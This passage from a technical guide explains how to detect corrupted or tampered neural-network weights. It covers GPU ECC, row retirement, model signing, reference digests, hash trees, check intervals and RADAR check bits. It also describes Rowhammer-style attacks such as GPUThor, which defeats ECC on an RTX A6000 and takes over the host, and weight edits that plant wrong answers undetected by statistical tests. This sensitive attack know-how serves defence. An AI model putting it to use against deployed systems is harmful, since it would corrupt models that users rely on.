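ECC may also be off, since it is optional on many workstation cards. On the RTX A6000, the card that GPUHammer targeted, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows some work by up to 10%. Some cloud providers leave ECC off and do not let customers turn it on. Nvidia's *Dynamic Page Retirement* (2019) notes that a GPU with ECC disabled detects no new memory errors, so an error count of zero is reassuring only if ECC is on.

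### Scrubbing and the retirement of bad memory

ECC checks a block only when something reads it. A flip in a rarely used weight can remain in memory until a second flip in the same block makes the error uncorrectable. Scrubbing prevents this build-up by reading through all of memory in the background, often about once a day on a server, and writing back the correct value wherever it finds a single flip. If flips occur independently, scrubbing twice as often halves the rate of double errors.

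A busy language model gets much of the benefit of scrubbing without it, because the GPU reads nearly every weight on each pass and Nvidia's driver has rewritten corrected data since the Kepler generation of 2012. Rarely used entries in a recommendation model's embedding tables, or the weights of an idle replica, can go unread for much longer. Scrubbing offers little protection against Rowhammer, which can flip several bits of a block within a few hundredths of a second.

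Scrubbing can't cure a permanent fault. Cisco, in a guide to the memory in its servers, advises that corrected errors that keep recurring at one location may indicate a hardware defect. The remedy is to stop using that part of the memory, and Nvidia's GPUs do this in several ways:

| GPUs | What they take out of use | When the change takes effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Ampere generation of 2020 | A 64-kilobyte page | When the driver next restarts the GPU | 64 pages |
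| Ampere and later | A row of memory, replaced by a spare row | At the next GPU reset | 8 rows per bank and 512 per GPU |
| A100 and H100, in addition | The page that contains the error, until the reset | For new memory allocations, without a reset | None stated |
| Some Blackwell models, in addition | A whole memory channel, replaced by a spare | At the next reboot | The number of spare channels |

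Older GPUs retire a page after one double-bit error or two single-bit errors at the same address. In the single-bit case, the program keeps using the suspect page until the restart. On newer GPUs, Nvidia's *RMA Policy* makes a card eligible for replacement once it tries and fails to substitute a row, for example because the bank has already used its eight spares. The Blackwell feature described in Nvidia's *RAS Repair* replaces the channel at the third uncorrectable error in one bank.

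An uncorrectable error disrupts a running model but is fairly safe, because the driver stops the affected program, which then has to reload its weights from the file. On the A100 and H100, other programs on the same GPU usually continue. On workstation cards such as the A6000, every program on the GPU stops until somebody resets it.

### GPUThor

After GPUHammer in July 2025, Nvidia advised turning on ECC. In a notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the company reported the researchers' finding that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". ECC did mitigate the attack the researchers had demonstrated, which flipped about 16 bits per gigabyte. But according to the University of Toronto, they also warned that later attacks with more flips might overwhelm ECC.

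In August 2026 the same group published such an attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). They first tested four workstation cards with ECC off (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), attacking four memory banks on each card for a day per bank. The cards had between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. At that density, some flips fell within the same 16 bytes. The team found 387 cases of two flips and, on the A5000, two cases of three.

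They then turned ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let them enable it. Across four banks, the A6000 had 94 uncorrectable errors, about one per hour of the attack, and each one made the card unusable until a reset. In another case, three bits flipped in the same block. As in the eight-bit example, the hardware changed a fourth bit and recorded a corrected error, and the program continued with wrong data.

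Lin and colleagues used such flips to corrupt page tables, as GPUBreach had done, and so gain control of the host computer. How long this took depends on whether ECC was on:

| RTX A6000 | Finding usable flips | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer's method, ECC off | 20.4 hours | 21.9 hours |
| GPUThor, ECC off | 0.3 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| GPUThor, ECC on | About 4 days | About 4 days |

Once the team knew where the usable bit flips were, the last stage of the attack took less than two minutes with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack gained control of all four cards with ECC on, but the paper shows this only for the A6000.

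The attackers could use even errors that ECC detected, because after an uncorrectable error, GPU programs could keep using the wrong data for up to ten milliseconds before the driver stopped them. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in places the attack could use. Those 26 gave control of the host only when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which host memory a device can reach, was off. The single triple flip also worked with the IOMMU on.

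As with GPUBreach, the main danger to a model is that an attacker gains write access through the page tables. Changing a chosen weight directly would require three or more flips in the right block, and the team found one silent triple flip in four banks. If the attacker's program writes new weights instead, the hardware computes valid check bits for them. ECC would miss a silently miscorrected weight, which The Next Web describes as one that "nobody will find", but a comparison with a trusted copy would reveal it.

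Nvidia does not publish the details of its ECC. Lin and colleagues inferred from the pattern of errors that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data. This can't be a full SECDED code. One of the eight check bits is needed to distinguish an odd number of flipped bits from an even number, and the other seven can identify only 128 positions, but the data and check bits together contain 136 bits. Either the layout differs from the one they inferred, or some double flips go undetected.

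### Which products GPUThor did not affect, and Nvidia's response

The same attack caused no flips on an RTX 3080 Mobile, an A10, an L4, an L40, an RTX 4090, an A30 or the workstation cards of the newer Ada generation. The team tested one gigabyte of memory on each. Nvidia also reported no flips on the GDDR6X or HBM2e devices it tested, according to CyberInsider (2026). HBM is the stacked memory in most data-centre GPUs. Lin and colleagues caution that the cards may have different defences, which a more sophisticated attack could get past.

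The paper argues that a triple flip would also go undetected in the A100, a widely used data-centre GPU, because the A100's ECC is of the same strength. But nobody has shown that GPUThor can flip bits in an A100, and it flipped none in the A30, which uses the same chip design.

The team informed Nvidia on 29 April 2026, and the company issued a security notice on 21 August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a research-computing network that passed the guidance on to its members, operators should keep ECC on but not treat it as a complete defence. They should also turn on the IOMMU and verify that it works, review who shares each GPU, and monitor memory errors and unexpected resets. Nvidia recommends data-centre products where the stakes are higher. A driver update does not fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory hardware.

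### Error counters as a warning

Rowhammer usually causes many harmless bit flips for each one useful to the attacker. With ECC off, the A6000 had 57,247 flips and 53 cases of two flips within 16 bytes, or about one case per thousand flips. With ECC on, most of those flips would have appeared as corrected errors. A sudden rise in corrected errors can therefore reveal an attack before it succeeds, and GPUThor advises operators to treat such a rise as an attack in progress.

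Failing memory can also cause a spike. In either case the operator should move the model to another card and compare the weights on the first card with a trusted copy. Operators need to know the normal rate to recognize a spike, so it helps to save the counts every few minutes, along with a record of whose programs were running. Saving them also helps because some counters return to zero when the driver restarts, and an attacker may have looked for weak cells days before using them.

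Uncorrectable errors and replaced rows warrant a separate alert. Nvidia's driver writes numbered messages to the system log: 94 for an uncorrectable error confined to one program, 95 for one that may have affected others, 63 when it records a row for replacement, and 64 when it fails to record one. Facebook Research's *row_remap*, a health check for computing clusters, looks for GPUs with pending or failed row replacements.

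The counters have several blind spots:

- **Miscorrected flips:** a triple flip may add one to the count of corrected errors, exactly as a harmless single flip does, and it triggers no row replacement.
- **Saturation:** Lin and colleagues found that the corrected-error counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stopped rising.
- **Reporting thresholds:** on BlueField, Nvidia's data processing unit, the operating system hears of corrected errors only after 5,000 have occurred, unless someone changes the default, according to Nvidia's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide*.
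- **Correction inside the memory chip:** newer memory types such as HBM3 and GDDR7 have their own ECC on the chip, which can make errors less visible to the rest of the system.

A rising count of memory errors is good evidence of a problem, but a flat count is only weak evidence that the weights are intact. An attacker who changes the weights through software causes no memory errors.

### Encryption does not prevent changes

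Some servers encrypt their memory so that someone who taps the memory chips cannot read the contents. Encryption alone does not protect the contents from change, because decryption turns any block of bits into some result. An altered block therefore decrypts to a wrong value without an error message.

The size of the error depends on the encryption method. Server processors commonly use AES-XTS, which encrypts 16 bytes at a time. If one bit of an encrypted block flips and ECC does not correct it, all 16 bytes decrypt to effectively random bits. For a model in FP16, that means eight random weights. Seven of the 32 possible exponents give a magnitude of at least 1,024 or an invalid value, so the probability of at least one such weight among the eight is 1 − (25/32)⁸, or about 86%. An attacker can't choose the new values, which makes it much harder to plant a particular false answer, but crude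 damage becomes easier. Other methods encrypt each bit separately, so a flip in the encrypted data flips the same bit of the weight.

An integrity tag makes such changes detectable. The memory controller computes the tag, a short number, from the block, its address and a secret key, and stores it with the block. On every read, it recomputes the tag and reports an error if the two differ. Without the key, an attacker has to guess the tag. Intel's TDX, which isolates virtual machines on server processors, has an optional mode with 28-bit tags, so a guess succeeds about once in 268 million attempts. AMD's comparable SEV-SNP encrypts memory and controls which software may write to each page, but it stores no tags, so it can't detect a bit flip in the memory chips this way.

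Both products protect host memory, but the working copy of the weights is usually in the accelerator's memory. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential-computing mode that encrypts data on its way to the GPU and checks a tag when it arrives. The GPU then keeps the weights in its main memory unencrypted and without tags, relying on ECC and access controls. Researchers have proposed tags for accelerator memory, but a product advertised as having encrypted memory or confidential computing may not have them. Buyers can ask the maker whether the accelerator checks a tag on every read from its main memory.

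Even where tags exist, the controller computes a new one for every permitted write. Malicious code inside the program that runs the model can therefore change weights without causing a mismatch.

### Configuration readback in programmable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. Engineers use FPGAs to run small networks in places such as cameras, vehicles and spacecraft. Configuration memory inside the chip determines what each small logic block computes and how the blocks connect. A flipped bit in this memory can change the circuit, so a multiplier may give wrong results even when every weight is correct. Reading back the weights would not reveal this fault.

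Many FPGAs therefore check their configuration continually while they run. In AMD's 7-series chips, the configuration consists of frames of 3,232 bits, each including 13 check bits. A circuit on the chip reads each frame in turn, recomputes its check bits and can correct a single flipped bit. It can also compare a check code for the whole configuration with a stored one. A full pass usually takes well under a second, which shortens the exposure window (the time between a change and its detection or removal).

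Whether this protects the weights depends on where the designer put them:

| Where the weights are | Does configuration readback cover them? |
|---|---|
| Built into the logic as constants | Yes |
| Logic blocks used as small writable memories | Usually not, because the check skips contents that can change during operation |
| Larger on-chip memory blocks | Usually not, though many of these blocks have optional ECC |
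| Separate DRAM chips | No |

Most networks are too large to build into the logic, so their weights are usually stored in the on-chip memory blocks or in DRAM. For these networks, configuration readback checks the circuit that does the arithmetic but not the weights, which still need ECC or a separate check.

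## Reading the weights back and comparing them with a reference

Readback detects changes that ECC cannot, because it compares the weights in memory with a trusted record of their correct values. One changed bit causes a mismatch, even if the network's outputs still look normal. The comparison is reliable only if the record is correct, so most of the work is preparing the record before the first check.

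### Verifying the file

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, the most common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one bit of a file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest. An operator who has the right digest can check a file by hashing it and comparing the two. To let operators confirm that a digest is the right one, the publisher can add a digital signature made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify who signed the digest and that it has not changed.

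The current standard for signing models is the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, which the Open Source Security Foundation announced in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature stored in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model. The signature covers a manifest that lists every file in the release and its digest. Besides the weights, these files can include configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, a company certificate, or Sigstore, an open-source service that ties a signature to an account such as a GitHub login.

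To verify a release, the operator checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files and compares the results with those listed in the manifest. Sigstore's software package *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) does both. The operator also has to specify whose signature to accept, since an attacker can produce a valid signature under another name. Sigstore records each signing in a public log that nobody can edit undetected, so publishers can watch it for signatures made in their name. Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

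A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates that wrap a user's text before it reaches the model. The paper's attack works through the unsigned templates, and signing and verifying the whole release prevents it.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it from disk into memory. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes building the check into Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers, so that it happens before the model server receives the files. The proposal's "warn" mode reports a failed check but starts the model anyway. The paper advises using this mode only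 for a limited time during migration, because it gives no guarantee of integrity.

None of these checks closes the gap between verification and use that Eclypsium described. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) attributes this partly to the main processor usually doing the hashing while the GPU runs the model. The OMS software hashes only files and portions of files, not the weight matrices in a GPU's memory.

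Tampering can also go undetected if it happens before the file reaches the operator. Many people run a quantized model, a version of the original with its weights converted to a smaller number format, often four bits each. A signature on the original doesn't verify the converted file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it and be sure of getting the same bytes. The person who converted the model can sign the result, but that only identifies who made it, and a dishonest converter could sign a tampered file. The safest course is to verify the original, convert it in-house and sign the output.

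### Working out what should be in memory

The bytes in memory usually differ from those in the file, even after a perfect load. The loading program may convert or reorder the weights, split each matrix across several GPUs, or join small matrices into larger ones. A digest of the file will then not match a digest of the weights in memory, so the operator needs another set of digests for the bytes in memory.

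If the reference hash is computed from the weights in memory after loading, and the load corrupted them, the wrong weights will pass every later check. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can cause this deliberately by corrupting weights while a device loads them, without changing the file.

Instead, the operator should compute the expected bytes from the verified file on a separate, well-protected machine, and put a model into service only if the bytes in its memory match. This is easy for weights that the loader only rearranges. Suppose a matrix has the rows (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8), and the loader puts its left half on GPU A and its right half on GPU B. GPU A should then hold 1, 2, 5, 6 and GPU B should hold 3, 4, 7, 8. Neither sequence appears in the file, but a short program can produce both from the file and hash them.

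*BridgeHammer* (2026) tests a simple version of this for small image classifiers on a graphics processor that shares memory with the main processor. The researchers computed a SHA-256 digest offline, then hashed the weights in memory after loading them and before running the network. A mismatch stopped the run. Their prototype checked the weights once per deployment, so it would miss any later change.

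Conversion is harder to reproduce than rearrangement because it involves rounding. Liu and Tsai quantized a model with llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. They ran 16 configurations ten times each, and the same build on the same machine always produced identical bytes. But the default builds for two types of processor produced different bytes in three of the four formats. One build combined a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which rounds once instead of twice, and this occasionally made the program choose a different scale factor. Turning off the combined step with a compiler setting removed the difference.

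An operator whose loader quantizes weights should therefore compute the reference with the same software build, settings and type of processor as the loader uses. It is simpler to quantize once in advance and sign the result, so that loading involves no rounding.

Allowing for small differences is a poor substitute for an exact comparison. In one 4-bit model, the choice of build changed 0.22% of the weights, nearly all of them slightly. Liu and Tsai calculated that a test loose enough to accept the untampered builds they compared would also miss up to about two million small edits scattered through the model. They then made a few equally small edits to the numbers that represent a single word. The edited model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical tests flagged the change, although an exact comparison would have detected even one such edit.

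If the expected bytes are too hard to derive, the operator can load the same verified file on two machines and compare digests. If the digests match, an accidental error during loading is very unlikely. A match doesn't rule out tampering, since the same compromised software could have altered both copies identically.

A few details prevent false alarms:

- **Names instead of addresses:** PyTorch, a widely used framework, places the layers of a model wherever it finds free GPU memory, so their addresses can change at every restart. The reference should identify each matrix by its name and by the GPU that holds its part.
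- **Everything the network uses:** the reference should include scale factors and other small sets of numbers as well as the main matrices, but not unused padding, which may contain anything.
- **Software versions:** an update to the loader can change how it arranges the weights. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, records the versions of relevant packages next to the file's digest and checks both before loading, because a file can stay identical while the software around it changes.

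### Choosing a check value

The simplest check value is a sum. The stored weights 5, −12, 40 and 7 add up to 40. If the top bit of the 5 flips, it becomes −123 and the sum falls to −88, which reveals the change. But if the top bit of the −12 flips as well, it becomes 116 and the sum returns to 40. Better checksums make such coincidences rare. CRC-32, which many file formats and networks use, detects every single-bit flip and misses random corruption only about once in 4.3 billion cases. It doesn't protect against deliberate changes, because anyone can calculate which other bits to change to keep the CRC the same.

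A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 makes it infeasible to alter the weights without changing their digest. However, anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can overwrite the stored digest can replace it with one that matches the altered weights.

An attacker without the secret key can overwrite stored keyed codes, also called message authentication codes, but can't produce valid ones. The integrity tags in some encrypted memory work the same way. Keyed codes are useful when the check values have to be stored next to the weights, where an attacker may reach them. The key must then be stored elsewhere. If it is in the program that runs the model, a malicious package in that program can read it. Each code should also cover the model's version and the block's position, or an attacker could copy an old block and its valid code over a new one.

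*SILK* (2026), a design for accelerators that check data as it streams in, describes a trade-off in how much data each keyed code should cover. A 16-byte code for every 64 bytes of weights adds 25% to the memory the weights need. A code for every 8,192 bytes adds only 0.2%, but the hardware must read all 8,192 bytes before it can verify any of them. That delay is harmless for occasional readback, so large blocks are the better choice there.

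With large models, it helps to arrange the digests in a hash tree (Merkle tree). The software hashes each block separately, then keeps hashing the digests in pairs until only one, the root, is left. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses blocks of 8,192 bytes by default. A language model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 GB, or 1,953,125 such blocks. Their SHA-256 digests take up 62.5 MB, and the pairing takes 21 rounds.

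A change to any block changes the root. If the operator has also kept the digests from every round (about 125 MB in all), they can find an altered block in 21 steps by comparing the old and new trees from the root down. Thousands of GPU threads can hash blocks at once, whereas ordinary SHA-256 has to process a file from beginning to end. The root differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same data, so the operator can't take it from an OMS manifest and has to compute it from the verified file.

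| Check value | Accidental changes | Deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Detects any single flip, but several can cancel out | No protection |
| CRC-32 | Detects nearly all | No protection |
| Cryptographic hash | Detects all, for practical purposes | Detects them if the attacker can't replace the digest |
| Keyed code | Detects all, for practical purposes | Detects them if the attacker can't obtain the key |
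| Hash tree | As for a cryptographic hash, and locates the block | As for a cryptographic hash |

CRC-32 on each block is enough for a machine exposed only to radiation and wear, but a hash tree is a good default if an attacker might tamper with the weights.

### Storing the reference

The program that runs the model should not be able to write to the reference. Otherwise a malicious package inside that program, like the one in Stojaczyk and Tinoco's demonstration, could change the weights and then update the digests to match. Horvath and colleagues advise checking weights periodically against digests in secure storage.

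A separate monitoring server can hold the reference digests and compare them with digests that the GPU machine computes and sends. This needs almost no network capacity because the root of a hash tree is only 32 bytes. The monitor still relies on the GPU machine to compute the digests correctly, which malicious firmware could prevent.

Signing the reference also helps, because the operator can then keep copies in several places and detect any that change. But an old reference still has a valid signature, so the monitor also needs a record of which version each machine should be running.

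How much reference data to store depends on what the operator wants to learn from a mismatch. A root hash shows only that something changed, while the 62.5 MB of block digests narrow the change down to 8,192 bytes. A full copy takes 16 GB but shows exactly which bits changed. It makes sense to keep the digests on the monitor and the full copy on disk, where the operator can verify it before using it. A bit flip in the reference would make intact weights look altered, so the monitor should keep a second copy of the reference to check before raising an alarm.

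### Reading back, comparing and logging

The weights stay constant while a network runs, so a server can keep answering requests during readback. The check has to read the memory that the network uses, not a leftover copy. On a CPU, a read may return a recently used block from the cache and miss a bit flip in DRAM, so the software should clear those cache entries first. With ECC on, single-bit flips appear in the error counters rather than as mismatches.

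If a block doesn't match, the software should read it again. A match on the second attempt points to a transient fault in the read or the hashing. If the mismatch remains, the operator should save the block before anything overwrites it, then compare it with the full copy to find which bits changed.

A useful log entry records:

- the time, the machine, the serial number of the GPU and the version of the model
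- the name of the matrix and the position of the block
- the expected and actual digests, and the bits that changed
- the hardware's memory-error counts at that moment

The log should also record successful checks. If a block later fails to match the reference, the change could have happened at any time since its last successful check, so the model's answers from that period are suspect. The log should go to another machine, because an attacker who can alter weights may also be able to delete local records.

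### What a full check costs

An Nvidia H100 can read its own memory at 3,350 GB a second, so reading 16 GB of weights once takes about 5 milliseconds (16 ÷ 3,350 seconds). Copying them to the host over a link that carries 64 GB a second takes 0.25 seconds (16 ÷ 64).

Hashing takes longer, especially on the main processor. Gan and Ghodsi report that the main processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which occupied 8.6 GB in their tests. Hashing the weights directly on an RTX A6000 GPU was up to 269 times as fast. If both figures refer to the same hash function, the GPU took about 0.1 seconds, and a 16 GB model would take about 0.18 seconds. With SHA-256, the GPU was at most 30 times as fast, because many main processors have special instructions for that function.

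| Step, for 16 GB of weights | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Reading on an H100 | 5 milliseconds |
| Copying to the host | 0.25 seconds |
| Hashing on an A6000, at the fastest rate implied by *Sentry* | 0.18 seconds |
| Hashing on the main processor, at the slowest rate in *Sentry* | 48 seconds |
| Hashing at the rate in *BridgeHammer* | 2 minutes |

The last row scales up a prototype's measurement of 206 milliseconds for a network of 24.3 mebibytes (about 25 megabytes). The prototype would be far too slow for a large language model, but it suits the small networks it was built to protect. Spoczynski and Melara expect GPU hashing to take less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The results in *Sentry* imply about 11 milliseconds per gigabyte, on a card with slower memory than an H100. An operator should plan with the slower figure, because Spoczynski and Melara base their estimate mainly on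 memory bandwidth.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Gan and Ghodsi's simplest method first copies all the layers into one continuous block of memory, which doubles the space the model needs, and a busy GPU rarely has that much free. Their in-place method reads each layer where it is stored. It needs only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL and was also the fastest in most tests. Hashing each layer separately was usually the slowest, particularly for a network with 932 small layers.

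*Sentry* hashes weights on the GPU and assumes that the attacker acts before the weights reach the GPU. The same code can run again at any time to look for later changes, but it would then be running on a machine that the attacker has access to.

### Random samples and rotating scans

An operator can spread the work over time by checking part of the model in each pass. If each pass checks a random 1% of the blocks, it has a 1% chance of finding a single altered block. If ten blocks have been altered, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

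Repeating random passes raises the chance of detection slowly. If each pass checks a random 1% of the model, a single altered block has a 37% chance of escaping 100 passes, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A 99% chance of detection takes 459 passes. A rotating scan does the same work per pass but checks a different 1% each time until it has covered the whole model, so it finds the block within 100 passes, and after about 50 on average.

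Liu and Tsai likewise note that spot-checking a converted file works worst when the fewest blocks have changed. If m of a model's N blocks have changed, the number of blocks a random check must cover is roughly proportional to N/m. These small changes are the most important to catch in a deployed network, because one well-chosen bit flip can ruin a language model.

Random sampling works well against widespread edits. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights occupies 4,096 blocks. If an edit like Stealthium's alters all of them, a random 1% sample of the model will almost certainly include some. A rotating scan that checks 1% of the model per pass, in order, could take up to 100 passes to reach that matrix. Spreading each pass across the model avoids this delay. One pass checks blocks 1, 101, 201 and so on, and the next checks blocks 2, 102, 202 and so on. Each pass then includes about 41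 blocks of the altered matrix, and the scan still covers every block within 100 passes.

A fixed order is predictable, so an attacker who can watch the scan could alter a block just after its check and restore it before the next. Shuffling the order for each full round makes this harder, but it lengthens the maximum gap between checks of a block to 199 passes, which occurs when the block comes first in one round and last in the next.

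### How long a change can go unnoticed

The exposure window depends on the interval between checks. If the software reads each block every T seconds, a change that happens just after a read goes undetected for T seconds. If changes are equally likely at any moment, the average is T/2. In a rotating scan, T is the time needed to check the whole model, so checking 1% of the model every second gives a window of up to 100 seconds, or 50 on average. The operator's response time adds to this.

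The table assumes full checks of 0.18 seconds each and a server that answers 20 requests a second.

| Interval between full checks | Longest window | Answers at risk, on average | Share of time spent hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 864,000 | 0.0002% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 36,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 600 | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 100 | 1.8% |

Checking once a minute instead of once a day cuts the number of answers at risk by a factor of 1,440 and uses about a third of a percent of the GPU's time. Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, the server can hold each answer until the next check succeeds. Holding answers adds a delay, and the check still misses a change that someone reverses before it runs.

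In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) describe a system that normally tests a language model after every request. They argue that longer intervals between tests can also be safe because flipping bits takes much effort, and cite research in which one effective flip took about 30 hours per bank of GPU memory.

That figure was out of date by 2026. GPUThor, which Lin and colleagues used to take over a host machine, needed only about a minute with ECC off, but still needed days with ECC on. Attackers who can write to memory directly, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, don't have to wait for bit flips.

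The argument would fail even if every flip took 30 hours, because the exposure window begins when a weight changes, not when the attacker starts work. An attacker could spend 30 hours preparing, flip the bit one minute after a daily check, and have nearly a full day before the next. Slow attacks do limit how many flips can build up between checks, but a single flip can be enough to damage a language model.

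### Updates, adapters and other planned changes

Operators also change weights on purpose, and they will soon ignore or switch off a check that raises an alarm at every update. To avoid this, the operator prepares the new reference before installing the new weights. CoSAI recommends a new signature whenever someone fine-tunes, quantizes or otherwise alters a model. The operator derives the expected bytes from the newly signed file and gives their digests to the monitor. Each server then stops taking requests, loads the new weights, and returns to service only if their digests match the monitor's.

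Large services update their servers a few at a time, so two versions of a model run at once during an update. The monitor should compare each server with the version it is supposed to have. If the monitor accepted either version on any server, an attacker could restore an old model with a known weakness. Any pause in checking during an update should have a time limit, since an attacker could otherwise avoid detection by keeping a server in maintenance mode indefinitely. Nobody should clear an alarm by recording the current contents of memory as the new reference, because the monitor would then accept any tampered weights as correct.

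A model may also need several references, because splitting it across four GPUs instead of two, or moving it to a different type of GPU, changes the bytes on each device even though the weights are the same.

Adapters need their own digests. Spoczynski and Melara add that the record should tie each adapter to the base model it was made for. If the server keeps adapters separate from the base weights, the reference for the base weights stays valid when adapters are loaded or removed. Some servers instead merge the adapter into the base weights to save time, which changes every matrix the adapter applies to. The operator then has to derive the expected bytes for the merged weights.

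Removing such an adapter by subtraction may not restore the original bytes, because of rounding. In FP16, adding an adjustment of 0.03 to a weight of 0.10004 gives 0.13000, and subtracting 0.03 from that gives 0.09998. The difference hardly affects the model's answers, but the weight no longer matches the reference. The server should reload the original weights instead of subtracting.

With a hash tree, small updates take little computation. If fine-tuning changes one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the software has to rehash only that matrix's 4,096 blocks and the digests above them, rather than nearly two million blocks.

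Some models change constantly. A recommendation service may update its embedding tables every few minutes as new products appear, so a reference made before deployment soon goes out of date. The program that updates the model must then update the reference too, through a channel that other programs can't use. A lattice hash is convenient for this because it adds up the digests of all the blocks. When a block changes, the program can subtract its old digest and add the new one without touching the rest. Gan and Ghodsi implement this with 64-byte digests, while the usual version uses about 2,048 bytes. Shorter sums make it easier for an attacker to find changes that cancel out, so a hash tree is safer where tampering is a concern.

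## Check values computed while the network runs

A server that reads back its weights once a minute can send hundreds of wrong answers before the next check. To remove that wait, a system can check each weight as the processor fetches it, so that an altered weight triggers an alarm the first time the network uses it. But hashing every weight on every pass would make a chatbot roughly ten times slower. An RTX A6000 needs about 0.02 seconds to read 16 GB of weights for one pass, and about 0.18 seconds to hash them at the rate that *Sentry* implies. Designers have instead used check values of only a few bits, or checked only part of the network, and their schemes miss some changes that a full hash would find.

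### Two check bits per group in RADAR

Li and colleagues designed RADAR to catch the flips that progressive bit search prefers, which are mostly in the top bits of small weights. It checks 8-bit weights on their way from DRAM into the processor's cache. The software prepares the check values before deployment:

1. It deals the weights of each layer into groups, as a dealer deals cards, so that neighbours land in different groups. In a layer of 128 weights with eight groups, the first group gets weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. The spacing is secret and can differ between layers.
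2. It uses a secret 16-bit key for each layer to decide whether to add or subtract each weight.
3. It works out the total M for each group and keeps two bits, floor(M/256) mod 2 and floor(M/128) mod 2. Floor means rounding down to a whole number, and mod 2 gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one.

While the network runs, the processor repeats the calculation on the weights it has fetched and compares the two bits with the stored ones.

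Flipping the top bit of a weight changes its value by 128, so M also rises or falls by 128. The floor of M/128 then changes by exactly 1, switching between even and odd, which changes the second check bit. RADAR therefore catches any odd number of top-bit flips in a group, including a single flip.

Two flips leave the second check bit unchanged. The first check bit changes if the flips move M by 256 in total, but not if they cancel out. The four weights in the earlier checksum example are 5, −12, 40 and 7, and their plain sum is 40. If the key adds 5 and 40 but subtracts −12 and 7, the sum with secret signs is 5 + 12 + 40 − 7 = 50. Both sums give the check bits 0 and 0.

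| Weights whose top bits flip | Directions of the flips | Plain sum | Caught? | Sum with secret signs | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One flip | −88 | Yes | −78 | Yes |
| 5 and 40 | Same | −216 | Yes | −206 | Yes |
| 5 and 7 | Same | −216 | Yes | 50 | No |
| 5 and −12 | Opposite | 40 | No | −206 | Yes |
| −12 and 7 | Opposite | 40 | No | 50 | No |

If two weights have different secret signs in the sum, the check detects a pair of opposite flips but misses a pair of flips in the same direction. An attacker could be certain that a plain sum would miss an opposite pair, but random signs give every pair a 50% chance of going undetected, and the attacker can't tell which pairs will.

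Secret signs weaken detection when the attacker knows nothing about the scheme. On ResNet-18, nearly all the top-bit flips went from 1 to 0, so a plain sum would catch about 97% of random pairs, compared with 50% with secret signs. The 16-bit key is also short, so it has to repeat within a group of 512 weights. If it repeats in order, weights 16 places apart always get the same sign, and an attacker who had also worked out the grouping could exploit that.

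Spreading neighbouring weights across different groups matters more than the signs, because it makes two flips less likely to fall in the same group. In their 2021 tests, Li and colleagues ran 100 attacks of ten flips each, and RADAR found about 9.6 flips per attack on average on ResNet-18. On ResNet-20, with neighbouring weights in the same group, it found nearly all the flips when groups were very small but only about seven in ten with groups of 64 weights.

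One detected flip is enough to raise an alarm, so a whole attack escapes detection much less often than a single flip does. In a simulated layer of only 512 weights, divided into groups of 32, ten random top-bit flips escaped detection about once in 100,000 rounds. Unchanged weights always give the same sum, so there are no false alarms as long as the stored bits are correct.

With groups of 512 weights, the check bits for ResNet-18 need 5.6 KB, which fits in on-chip memory that Rowhammer does not reach. In a simulation of an eight-core Arm processor, RADAR added 0.58% to the running time without interleaving (dealing out the weights across groups) and 1.83% with it. The paper's headline figure of under 1% therefore excludes interleaving, which was used to get the 9.6-flip result. A CRC on the same groups added nearly 10% to the running time and needed 36.4 KB. At RADAR's rate, a language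 model with 8 billion weights would need about 4 MB of check bits, but the tests covered only image classifiers.

Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows a sum check is in use but not the key or the spacing. This attacker added ten extra flips to ResNet-20, in directions meant to cancel the original ten. Detection fell sharply without interleaving but stayed near its usual level with it.

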